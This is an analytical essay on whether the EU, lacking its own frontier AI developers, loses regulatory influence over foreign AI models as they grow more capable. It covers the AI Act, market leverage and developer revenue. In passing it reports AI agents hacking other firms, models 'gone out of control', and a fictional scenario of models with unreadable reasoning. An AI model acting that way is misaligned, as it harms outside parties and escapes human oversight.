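# The argument that rule-makers without frontier AI developers lose influence as AI advances

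## How can a government shape AI that is built in another country?

The European Union has the world's most detailed law on advanced artificial intelligence, but companies elsewhere, mostly in the United States, build the most capable models. The EU's influence over these companies comes from what they offer to people in Europe. Observers disagree about how long that influence will last. Some argue that a rule-maker with no leading AI company at home loses influence as the technology grows more capable. The argument applies equally to Japan, Canada and any other state that depends on models from abroad.

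A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. In late 2026 three American companies lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, but its parent company is American. Chinese developers are some months behind. Europe has its own developers, the best known of which is Mistral, in Paris. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND Europe, puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent. The research for the report stopped in November 2025, so these figures are about a year old.

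*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) starts by asking how an EU law can have a global effect when corporations outside the EU lead the development of AI. The usual answer is a theory about markets that is older than the current generation of AI.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU could regulate foreign business without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. A shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out the mechanism. A foreign company must meet EU rules or give up European customers, which would cost most companies more than adjusting. Once a company has adjusted, making one version of its product is often cheaper than making several, so it applies the European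 rule to everything it sells. This is the de facto Brussels effect, which requires no change in any other country's law.

The de jure Brussels effect happens when other governments copy the rule. A company that has already paid to meet the European standard has a reason to lobby for the same standard at home, where rivals that do not export still follow a laxer one. Governments also copy for their own convenience. Bradford (2021) pointed out in *The European Union in a globalised world* that EU rules are detailed and exist in many languages, which makes them easy for a country with fewer skilled officials and judges to adopt.

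Both forms come from market-access leverage, the power to make companies follow rules as a condition of selling in one's market. This is milder than coercion, since nobody forces a company to sell in Europe, but it works even if the company dislikes the rules. Bradford calls what the company faces "involuntary incentives".

The leverage works only under five conditions, and Bradford holds that all five must be present together.

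The first is market size, which Bradford measures relative to the company's other sales. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in scrapped cars made little difference to American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold a great many there, adapted.

A large market is no use without regulatory capacity, which means having officials who know enough to write and enforce rules, and the legal power to punish those who break them. The EU has plenty of this capacity in competition policy, where it has imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel. It has the least in foreign and security policy, where the member states have kept most of the authority.

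The rules must also be strict. A company that already meets a tougher standard elsewhere does not need to change anything to meet a lax one, so companies follow the strictest regulator's rules. Until the 1980s that regulator was often the United States, and European firms adjusted to American consumer and environmental rules. Then Europe tightened its standards, the United States did not, and American firms began adjusting to European rules.

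Fourth, the thing regulated must be unable to move away. European shoppers stay in Europe whatever the EU decides about food safety, but a European tax on financial transactions could send trading to financial centres abroad.

The last condition is that the product must be hard to split by region. Bradford calls this non-divisibility and considers it the most important part of the theory. When the EU passed its chemicals law, known as REACH, Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would comply, wherever it was sold, because separate production lines would have cost too much. Film distributors, by contrast, could split DVDs by using region codes, which let them vary content, price and release date by region. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities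 had cleared it. That ended the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in only some countries. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google could not easily separate its European data from the rest. Technical obstacles may not last, and Bradford noted that strict rules give companies a reason to invent products they can split.

The first four of these conditions let the EU control what foreign companies do in Europe, and only the fifth turns a European rule into a global one. A government can build institutions, write strict rules and choose to regulate consumers rather than capital. It has much less control over the relative size of its market, or over whether a technology can be split into regional versions. Bradford's 2014 figures gave the EU 500 million consumers and the world's largest economy, but they included Britain, which has since left.

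AI models fall between chemicals and DVDs in divisibility. One very expensive training run produces a model that is used worldwide, and a developer would be reluctant to repeat it for Europe alone. But the developer can change the product around the model at modest cost, by switching a feature off for European users, filtering their requests differently, or giving them a new model some months late. Rules on training are therefore more likely than rules on the finished service to affect what developers offer outside Europe.

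### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to. Almada and Radu explain that the Act rests on the EU's general power to harmonise the rules of its internal market. The Act is modelled on product-safety law, under which products must meet certain requirements before they go on sale. Most of it covers AI systems built for particular uses, such as deciding school admissions. General-purpose models fitted that scheme badly, and lawmakers added separate rules for them later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

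With technical standards running late, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The rules for high-risk uses now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's guidance.

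The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. According to EUbusiness, the Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb in its guidelines that such a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train.

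*Article 2* of the EU's AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, so a Californian company with no European office falls under the Act once it offers its model to Europeans. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some models that a company uses only internally also count, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act does not cover military and national-security uses, or most research and testing before release.

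Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the legal class for the most capable models. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. The Commission can also decide to put a smaller model in the class, and it can change the threshold as the technology advances.

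A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

Under *Article 53* every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office on request (the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
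- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of freely licensed open models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds duties for developers of models in the systemic-risk class. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against intruders.

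The EU's AI Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 fills in some of the detail. Developers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and developers who follow it are legally presumed to comply. A developer that uses neither has to show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

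The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request documents and information and demand access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

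The EU can fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, or refusing access to a model. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, sales in America and Asia also raise the maximum. The provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

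The first serious test of these powers came within weeks. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the conduct. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission had received answers from both companies and was still studying them, and that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month. The AI Office can therefore get American developers to answer its questions, but it is still unknown whether it can get them to change their behaviour.

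### Four meanings of "influence"

People who disagree about European influence often mean different things by it. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use "the Brussels effect" loosely, and separates four versions of it: EU law applies directly to companies abroad, foreign legislatures emulate it, companies voluntarily adopt it worldwide, and international agreements or standards incorporate it. Greenleaf's list classifies influence by how a rule spreads, but for a rule-maker without frontier developers, classifying it by what the rule changes abroad is more useful.

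In the least demanding sense, the EU shapes AI built elsewhere when it changes what a company does in Europe. For example, the company might file its documentation with the AI Office or withhold a feature from European users. The EU needs leverage only over that company to do this.

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when a company responds to EU law by changing what it does everywhere. For example, users in Texas or Mumbai might get a safeguard that no local law requires. This effect is hard to establish because developers adopt many safeguards for their own reasons, so a practice that matches the AI Act may not have resulted from it.

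Influence can also mean changing the laws other governments enact, either directly or through an international standard that they then write into law. These laws and company behaviour can change independently. Bradford observed that much of global business followed EU rules on competition, privacy and food safety while American law on those subjects stayed the same. A parliament can also copy the AI Act almost word for word without any frontier developer altering a model.

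Finally, a government may want to influence how a company develops a model, including how it trains the model, what it tests for, how well it guards against theft, and how it uses the model internally before release. Controls at the point of sale can address most of the harm from cars or toys, because most of it comes once the product reaches buyers, but an AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company. The EU's AI Act covers part of this period, since the duty to assess risk extends to risks from development and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. But both duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines, for models, as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research may therefore have neither duty.

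## What exactly is the argument, and who has made it?

People who expect Europe to lose influence over AI give several reasons, and few of them give all the reasons at once. The full argument has four premises:

1. Frontier developers know more about their models than outside regulators do, and this gap, which economists call an information asymmetry, widens as the models become more capable.
2. As models become more capable, developers have less need of the revenue from Europe, or from any other single foreign market.
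3. As models become more capable, more of their most important uses are military, secret or internal to the developer, where civil law such as the AI Act has little or no force.
4. As models become more capable, the government of the developers' home country takes more of the decisions about who may use them and how.

The conclusion is that a rule-maker without frontier developers loses influence over AI as AI becomes more capable.

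Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a rule-maker might make up for the loss in other ways. It might employ testers so skilled that developers want to work with them, or write technical standards that everyone finds convenient. It might control a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can hold up everyone who depends on it. Or it might join forces with other countries in the same position.

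### How the premises fit together

The premises about knowledge and revenue are independent. A regulator might understand a model perfectly but have no means of making the developer change it, or it might be able to demand any change without knowing which one to ask for. Either problem would reduce its influence, so refuting one of these premises does not refute the argument.

The premise about the home government makes the other three more likely. A government that sees a model as a strategic asset will want it for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose uses the AI Act exempts. It may classify information about the model, so foreign regulators learn less. It may also limit sales abroad, and European revenue then disappears whether or not the developer wanted it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it, also prevents regulators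 from seeing the model and gives the developer a use for its computers other than serving European customers.

All four premises therefore depend partly on whether Washington takes control of frontier AI, so they are not separate reasons to believe the conclusion. They could all come true within months if it did, but the premises about revenue and about uses outside civil law would lose much of their support if it left the developers alone.

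The claim is also about a trend. The EU could have a great deal of influence in 2026 and still be losing it. It could also have little influence but be gaining it, because its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models are only four months old. Whether one company obeys the AI Act therefore can't show if the argument is right. A fall in influence since 2024 wouldn't be enough either, because it could have other causes, such as Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 or European politicians' growing worry about over-regulation. The argument is right only if growing capability is causing the decline, whether directly or by changing how governments behave.

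### Early versions on the Effective Altruism Forum

An early form of the argument appeared around 2021 and 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some members were considering careers in Brussels and wanted to know whether the EU would matter to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

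One post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, compares two futures. In a "slow take-off", private companies improve AI step by step. In a "fast take-off", governments and a few companies race towards a sudden breakthrough, and the winner takes nearly everything. The author likens the fast take-off to the Manhattan Project. The author then checks whether five conditions for the Brussels effect hold in each future. These conditions are close to Bradford's, but the EU's interest in regulating replaces her condition of strict rules.

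| Condition | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in regulating | Met: the EU is already working on the AI Act and will probably continue | Met, for the same reason |
| Market size | Met: companies are unlikely to give up Europe to avoid its rules | Not met: winning the race brings so much profit and power that losing Europe is worth it |
| Regulatory capacity | Met: running the single market is one of the EU's core skills | Not met: member states block rules that hurt their interests, and the EU lacks the diplomatic tools to affect a race between other countries |
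| Targets that cannot move | Met: leaving the EU would cost people, firms and governments more than unregulated AI is worth to them | Not met: developers slowed by EU rules move away, or lose to rivals that do |
| Non-divisibility | Met: one compliant version is cheaper than several, as with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR | Met, for the same reason |

Since the Brussels effect needs all five, it would fail in the fast case even if only one of the three objections were sound.

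The market-size row is the revenue premise in its simplest form. It depends on one developer winning nearly the whole market. If several developers remain close competitors, as the three American leaders have so far, a company that left Europe would lose its customers there to the others.

The row on regulatory capacity is partly wrong. EU member states' governments vote on AI regulation in the Council by qualified majority, as Negele and colleagues point out, so no single government can block it. Foreign policy and taxation require unanimity. The AI Act has also become law since the post appeared, and the Commission can enforce it without another vote. None of this affects the point about diplomatic tools.

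The row on targets that cannot move switches from Europeans who might leave, in the slow case, to developers who might leave, in the fast case. A developer that moves its laboratory is still subject to the AI Act unless it gives up its European customers, so the fast case repeats the market-size objection.

In the comments, the author conceded that a fast take-off need not bring a race between governments or a single winner, and that the post bundled these together to get two distinct scenarios. This matters because the revenue premise depends on how large the prize is, while the premise about the home government depends on who runs the projects. Since then, parts of both scenarios have happened. Progress has been very fast, but private companies still lead it and still sell to Europeans.

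Another commenter doubted that companies would resist regulation at all. Their managers and shareholders might grow worried about losing control of AI and then welcome even expensive rules from a competent outside body. If so, a regulator could have influence without much leverage, but it would need to be competent, which gets harder if the premise about knowledge is right.

Other contributors to the forum collected arguments for and against the EU's relevance. The bluntest argument against it was that AGI might be developed through a military project, which European law would barely affect. The US Department of Defense, the National Security Agency or DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, might host such a project, and the EU has no comparable institutions. Even optimists did not expect the EU to have a serious military structure within ten years. The premise that the most important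 uses fall outside civil law originated here, and it has held up better than the claim that developers would move away.

Another objection was that European legislation would come too late to affect AGI if AGI was less than about five years off. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Slow law-making is a separate reason to expect a loss of influence, and it would also apply to a country with frontier developers.

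Sceptics also argued that EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earn more in Europe. This fits badly with the revenue premise, because European rules can slow the Americans only if they care about European sales.

On the other side, contributors noted that the EU was writing its rules early and that its legal definitions might shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. The EU also belonged to many of the international bodies that discuss AI. Some of those who favoured working in Brussels feared instead that the EU would pass rules that achieved nothing, like the cookie consent banners on websites. They imagined developers ticking a box to confirm that their algorithm shared humanity's values.

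### The argument since 2025

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues made a more cautious and much more detailed version of the argument in a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a non-profit research organisation. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared because its governments know too little about frontier AI, it lags in most of what AI development needs, and its plans are scattered across institutions.

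They warn that Europe could become a "rule-taker", whose preferences count for little in global AI governance, if it understands where AI is going but lacks the competitive position and leverage to act on its plans.

Their report supports the argument's premise about knowledge, but its evidence on revenue is mixed. Negele and colleagues write that, with no leading developers at home, European policymakers often rely on outside sources, which makes technical claims harder to assess. On revenue, they warn in a heading that the Brussels effect in AI "might not last forever", and write that companies will split their products by region if European rules seem unstable. But they also cite estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and reason that American developers will need foreign customers to recover the money, which would make Europe's market more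 valuable to them as AI capability rises.

They even conclude that Europe can set standards that shape global AI without hosting the leading companies, citing the number of large developers that signed the Code of Practice. They worry more that governments will treat advanced AI as a security matter and restrict access to it, even among allies. Their argument that rule-makers will lose influence therefore depends more on the premise about the home government than on the premise about revenue.

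*Europe 2031*, published in mid-2026 by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, presents a more pessimistic version of the argument. It is a scenario about a fictional Commission official, in which the events up to June 2026 are real and the rest are invented. Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker also worked on the RAND Europe report, so the two works are not independent.

In the story, a voluntary American security review becomes compulsory, and new models reach Europe months late. In 2028 developers release models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Experts in Brussels want the AI Office to stop this, but the Office is already in proceedings against two American companies, and relations with Washington are too strained for another dispute. By 2029 the world is short of computing power. The United States then limits a group of about 100 countries, including most of Europe, to 25 per cent of each developer's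 frontier capacity. European customers lose roughly half of the capacity they were using, while the developers lose almost nothing because they give it to American customers or use it for their own research.

Scarcity supports the revenue premise more convincingly than a race with one winner does. A company normally wants every customer it can get, but one already working at full capacity can replace a European customer with an American one. Even so, the developers in the story would prefer to keep Europe. They privately ask the White House to soften the limit because they fear losing future markets, but Washington overrules them.

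Juijn and colleagues present the decline as avoidable. In the epilogue, the official says that Europe could have raised its share of the world's computing capacity from 5 per cent to 15 or 20 per cent in five years, largely by helping American companies build data centres there quickly, and that the threat of losing this capacity would have restrained Washington. If this is right, a rule-maker without frontier developers can keep its influence as long as foreign developers depend on something within its borders.

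*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* objects that a scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. It sketches rival scenarios that seem equally plausible. In one, Europe builds data centres on a massive scale, sacrifices regional standards to do so, and gains little power over the United States. In another, access to the newest models matters only slightly.

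*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, a 2026 essay, argues by contrast that Europe cannot settle for second-best models, because even a brief lead can be an enormous advantage in cybersecurity, warfare and financial markets. It recommends that Europe reduce its dependence on American AI and make the United States depend on Europe in return. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company at first gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* similarly concludes from Washington's 2026 intervention over Anthropic's models that access may increasingly depend on export controls and security decisions.

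These essays are mainly about Europe's use of AI. A country can lose access to a technology and still have a say over the rules, but under the AI Act, losing access to a model also means losing that say, because the Act's duties for model developers do not apply to a model that the US government keeps off the EU market.

European disunity could make matters worse. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* points out that eastern member states need American troops to deter Russia, and might therefore yield to pressure from Washington. Japan and Canada also rely on American protection, but unlike the EU, they don't need 27 governments to agree before they resist.

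Perugini (2026), in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, argues that Europe loses regulatory sovereignty whether it enforces its AI rules or retreats from them. The retreat Perugini describes is the postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which is weak evidence about frontier developers because the delay did not cover their duties under the Act. The European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* recommends that Europe stop relying on exported regulation and turn its regulatory strength into "strategic capability".

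### The reply from the Centre for European Reform

Zach Meyers, then assistant director of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, gave a general reply in *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), an article for Competition Policy International. Meyers argued that the main drivers of the Brussels effect were still largely intact: Europe's importance as an importer of digital services, its relatively open markets, and the lack of any rival set of global standards.

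Meyers argues that the most important importers set the rules of cross-border trade, and that they need not be the largest economies. Meyers therefore thinks the EU's shrinking share of the world economy, which critics often point to, is the wrong measure. The EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, more than any other importer, and its share was still growing in 2023. Europe was the second-largest source of revenue, after the United States, for both Meta (22 per cent) and Apple (24 per cent), according to the annual reports that Meyers cites.

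Meyers adds that digital companies are easier to regulate in this way than manufacturers. A carmaker that dislikes European rules can sell its cars in another country instead. An online service is usually available worldwide already and costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, so a company that leaves Europe cannot replace the lost revenue elsewhere.

*Europe 2031* describes a scarcity of computing power that directly challenges this point. Running a frontier model uses expensive chips, and when there are too few of them, the capacity that served a customer in Milan can serve one in Chicago instead. AI would then be more like cars than like social media. Which description fits depends on how long the shortage lasts, which depends on chip factories and power stations as much as on AI.

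If the Brussels effect fades, Meyers expects the EU to be at fault. It might demand things that other countries cannot deliver, such as foreign cloud services that are immune to their own governments' laws. It might also pass rules that annoy consumers. Companies look bad if they give Europeans a benefit and deny it to everyone else, but they have good reason to limit an unpopular change to Europe. Microsoft sold versions of Windows without its media player only in Europe, and Meta offered its paid subscriptions only there. The EU had also passed more than a hundred digital laws in a few years, often in haste, and other countries are less likely to copy badly made laws. Meyers saw early signs of trouble in the growing number of services that companies delayed in Europe or withheld from it, including Apple's AI features.

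This is a different theory, which attributes Europe's decline to poor law-making that Europe can correct. The reply is strongest against the revenue premise, although Meta and Apple earn most of their money from advertising and devices, not from frontier models. It addresses the other premises less. Meyers foresaw that a second Trump administration might retaliate against European rules, but wrote before the US government began restricting access to the models.

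### What would show that the premises are true or false

Each premise predicts a change from one generation of models to the next.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge gap widens | Regulators learn about dangerous abilities and incidents later each time, and mainly from the developers | Outside testers keep finding serious problems that developers missed |
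| Developers need European revenue less | Europe's share of their sales falls, or they turn Europeans away at no cost to themselves | Europe's share holds up, and developers change products to stay in the market even when computing power is short |
| The most important uses fall outside civil law | Developers keep their best models for internal research or government customers for longer | The best models go on general sale soon after training, in Europe as well |
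| The home government takes control | Washington decides on the release or foreign use of one model after another, against developers' wishes | Its interventions stay rare and short, or American courts and Congress limit them |

The conclusion needs its own test, because all four premises could be true while Europe kept its influence by other means. The best evidence of decline would be that developers made fewer changes in response to European law with each generation of models, while the law and its enforcement stayed the same. But both have changed along with the models, so comparing Europe with other countries can help separate the causes. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its government employs a strong team of model testers. If Britain gained influence while the EU lost it, rising capability could not fully explain the EU's loss.

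## How much do frontier developers depend on European revenue?

One of the argument's four premises, that developers need European revenue less and less, is hard to check from published sales figures. The companies that publish regional figures every year earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to frontier models, have disclosed much less.

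### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the business ahead of a public share sale, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. That third includes Japan, India, South Korea and every other foreign market, so Europe's share must be smaller. Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*, puts total 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, so Europe brought in less than about $1.5 billion.

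A developer can have many European users without earning much revenue from them. Anthropic stated in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude, its family of models, came from outside the United States, but subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of its revenue that year.

OpenAI has published no regional revenue figures. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). By late October it was postponing the offering because of scandals over AI models that had gone out of control, according to trend.at's *Anthropic wirbt mit hohen Wachstumsraten um Investoren* (2026).

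Even with both prospectuses, Anthropic and OpenAI would be hard to compare because they count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* reports that OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If Europeans buy through cloud companies more often than Americans do, Anthropic's method makes Europe's share of revenue look larger than OpenAI's method would.

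| Company | European share of revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Less than about a third (2025) | All sales outside the United States come to about a third |
| OpenAI | No public figure | The prospectus is confidential |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 29% (2024) | Europe, the Middle East and Africa together |
| Microsoft | No separate figure | 49% came from outside the United States in the year to June 2025 |
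| Meta | 22% | Europe, as cited by Zach Meyers in 2025 |

The EU's share is lower than any of these figures for Europe, which include Britain and other countries where the AI Act does not apply.

Europe's share of a company's revenue can fall while the amount grows. According to Alphabet's annual reports, Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 33 per cent of its revenue in 2017 to 29 per cent in 2024, while the amount rose from $36 billion to $102 billion. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the share could fall more sharply and the amount could still rise. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Europe accounted for 15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and only 10 per cent in those nine months, the amount would still have risen from about $0.7 billion to $3.3 billion.

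Both the amount of European revenue and its share of worldwide revenue affect a company's decision about whether to sell in Europe. The amount determines whether European sales can cover the cost of lawyers, testers and paperwork, which depends more on how many models the company releases than on how many Europeans buy them. The smaller the share, the larger the maximum fine is relative to European sales, because the EU calculates that maximum from worldwide turnover.

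### When would a company leave?

A company can obey European rules, break them and risk a fine, or stop selling in Europe. It does better by staying if its European profit exceeds the cost of compliance, expected fines and the cost of delay:

mE > C + pF + D

E is a company's yearly revenue from Europe, and m is the fraction of it left after subtracting the costs the company would save by leaving. C is the yearly cost of complying. F is the size of a fine, and p is the chance of being fined in a given year. D is the profit lost because models reach Europe late.

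The cost of training a model should not be counted against European revenue, since the company pays it whether or not Europeans buy the result. European sales can therefore be worth keeping even for a company that makes no profit overall. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It spent 57 cents per dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, for research as well as for serving customers. Serving customers therefore cost less than 57 cents per dollar on average, which left more than 43 cents before the cloud companies' cut and other selling costs.

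The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. If Europe brings in a share s of that revenue, the maximum fine equals 0.03/s times a year's European revenue.

| Europe's share of revenue (s) | Maximum fine as a share of a year's European revenue | Equivalent in weeks of European sales |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5 |
| 15% | 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 30% | 16 |
| 3% | 100% | 52 |

A hypothetical company with €40 billion of annual worldwide revenue, 15 per cent of it from Europe, and a 40 per cent margin on European sales would make €2.4 billion a year in profit there. Suppose compliance costs €200 million a year, delays cost €300 million, and the company sees a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine of €1.2 billion. Its expected costs would be €800 million, so it would stay in Europe. It would stay even if it had to pay the maximum fine every year.

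If Europe's share falls to 3 per cent while worldwide revenue stays the same, European profit drops to €480 million and the cost of delay to €60 million, but the cost of compliance and the expected fine do not change. The costs now total €560 million, which is more than the profit, so the company leaves.

Without the fine, the company's costs would come to only €260 million, and it would stay. A developer with few European customers may therefore accept rules it knows how to meet but leave if it has to guess what the rules mean. Raising the maximum fine would make such a company more careful if it stayed, but also more likely to leave.

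The example assumes steady worldwide revenue, but frontier developers' revenue has not been steady. The EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous year's turnover, so the maximum lags far behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. If the EU fined Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be about $138 million, based on 2025 turnover of $4.585 billion. The company took in more than that on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum fine in 2027 could be much larger, at least $1 billion based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone.

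Google's position is different, since it could withdraw Gemini, its AI model, and keep selling advertising to Europeans. If European sales of Gemini made up 1 per cent of the turnover that the EU used to calculate the fine, the maximum fine would equal three years of those sales. A fine that large could be a strong reason to withdraw the model, but withdrawal could also damage products that earn far more in Europe, because Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software and Android.

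Anthropic, too, would probably lose more than its European sales by leaving Europe. Sacra notes that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A firm with offices in many countries might replace a supplier everywhere if it lost access in Europe. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, which would presumably object to losing their cut of any European sales. Many customers also use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new versions appear, so a rival could quickly pick up the abandoned business.

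### Scarce computing power

The calculation so far assumes that the chips serving Europeans would stand idle if the company left. That assumption is wrong when computing power is scarce, as in the scenario *Europe 2031*.

Computing power was already scarce in 2026. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year and still expected to have too little capacity to meet demand (Gerut, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power at higher prices, which took it from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

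When computing power is scarce, the left side of the inequality becomes European profit minus what the same computing power would earn elsewhere. The invented company above made a profit of €2.4 billion in Europe when Europe supplied 15 per cent of its revenue. If customers waiting in other countries could replace 90 per cent of that profit, Europe would be worth only €240 million to the company, less than the €800 million of expected costs. Exclusion would then cost the company a tenth as much as before, even though its European sales had not fallen.

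Developers may not be able to resell capacity so easily. A seller with a queue of customers normally raises its prices, but Anthropic estimated that price reductions cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively to win software developers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing power was short, but the companies still had to compete for customers, and one that dropped Europe could not count on finding replacements at the same price.

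Anthropic chose to buy expensive short-term computing capacity, and its accounts give a rough idea of how severe the shortage would have to be before dropping customers became more profitable. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. If all of that spending had gone on serving customers, dropping an average customer would have been more profitable only if short-term capacity cost more than about 1.72 times the average price Anthropic paid for capacity. The true threshold was higher, because part of the spending went on research and serving customers therefore took less computing power.

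The best alternative use of a developer's computing might be its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this may value an hour of computing for research at more than any customer would pay for it. Premise two would then come true in a way that cannot be seen in sales figures, since European revenue could keep growing while the developer became more willing to give it up.

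But the shortage may not last. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to buying or leasing computing power. Sacra puts $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031, which leaves about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue in late October 2026 was about $80 billion. Its sales need to grow a great deal to cover these commitments, and if the new data centres open before demand catches up, each large market will be harder to give up. This fits the argument of Negele and colleagues that rising training costs will make American developers need foreign customers more.

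A smaller country is in a weaker position than the EU during a capacity shortage. A developer could probably find new buyers within weeks for the capacity that served Canada. Reselling all of Europe's capacity at once would take longer and might push prices down.

### Investors and the stock market

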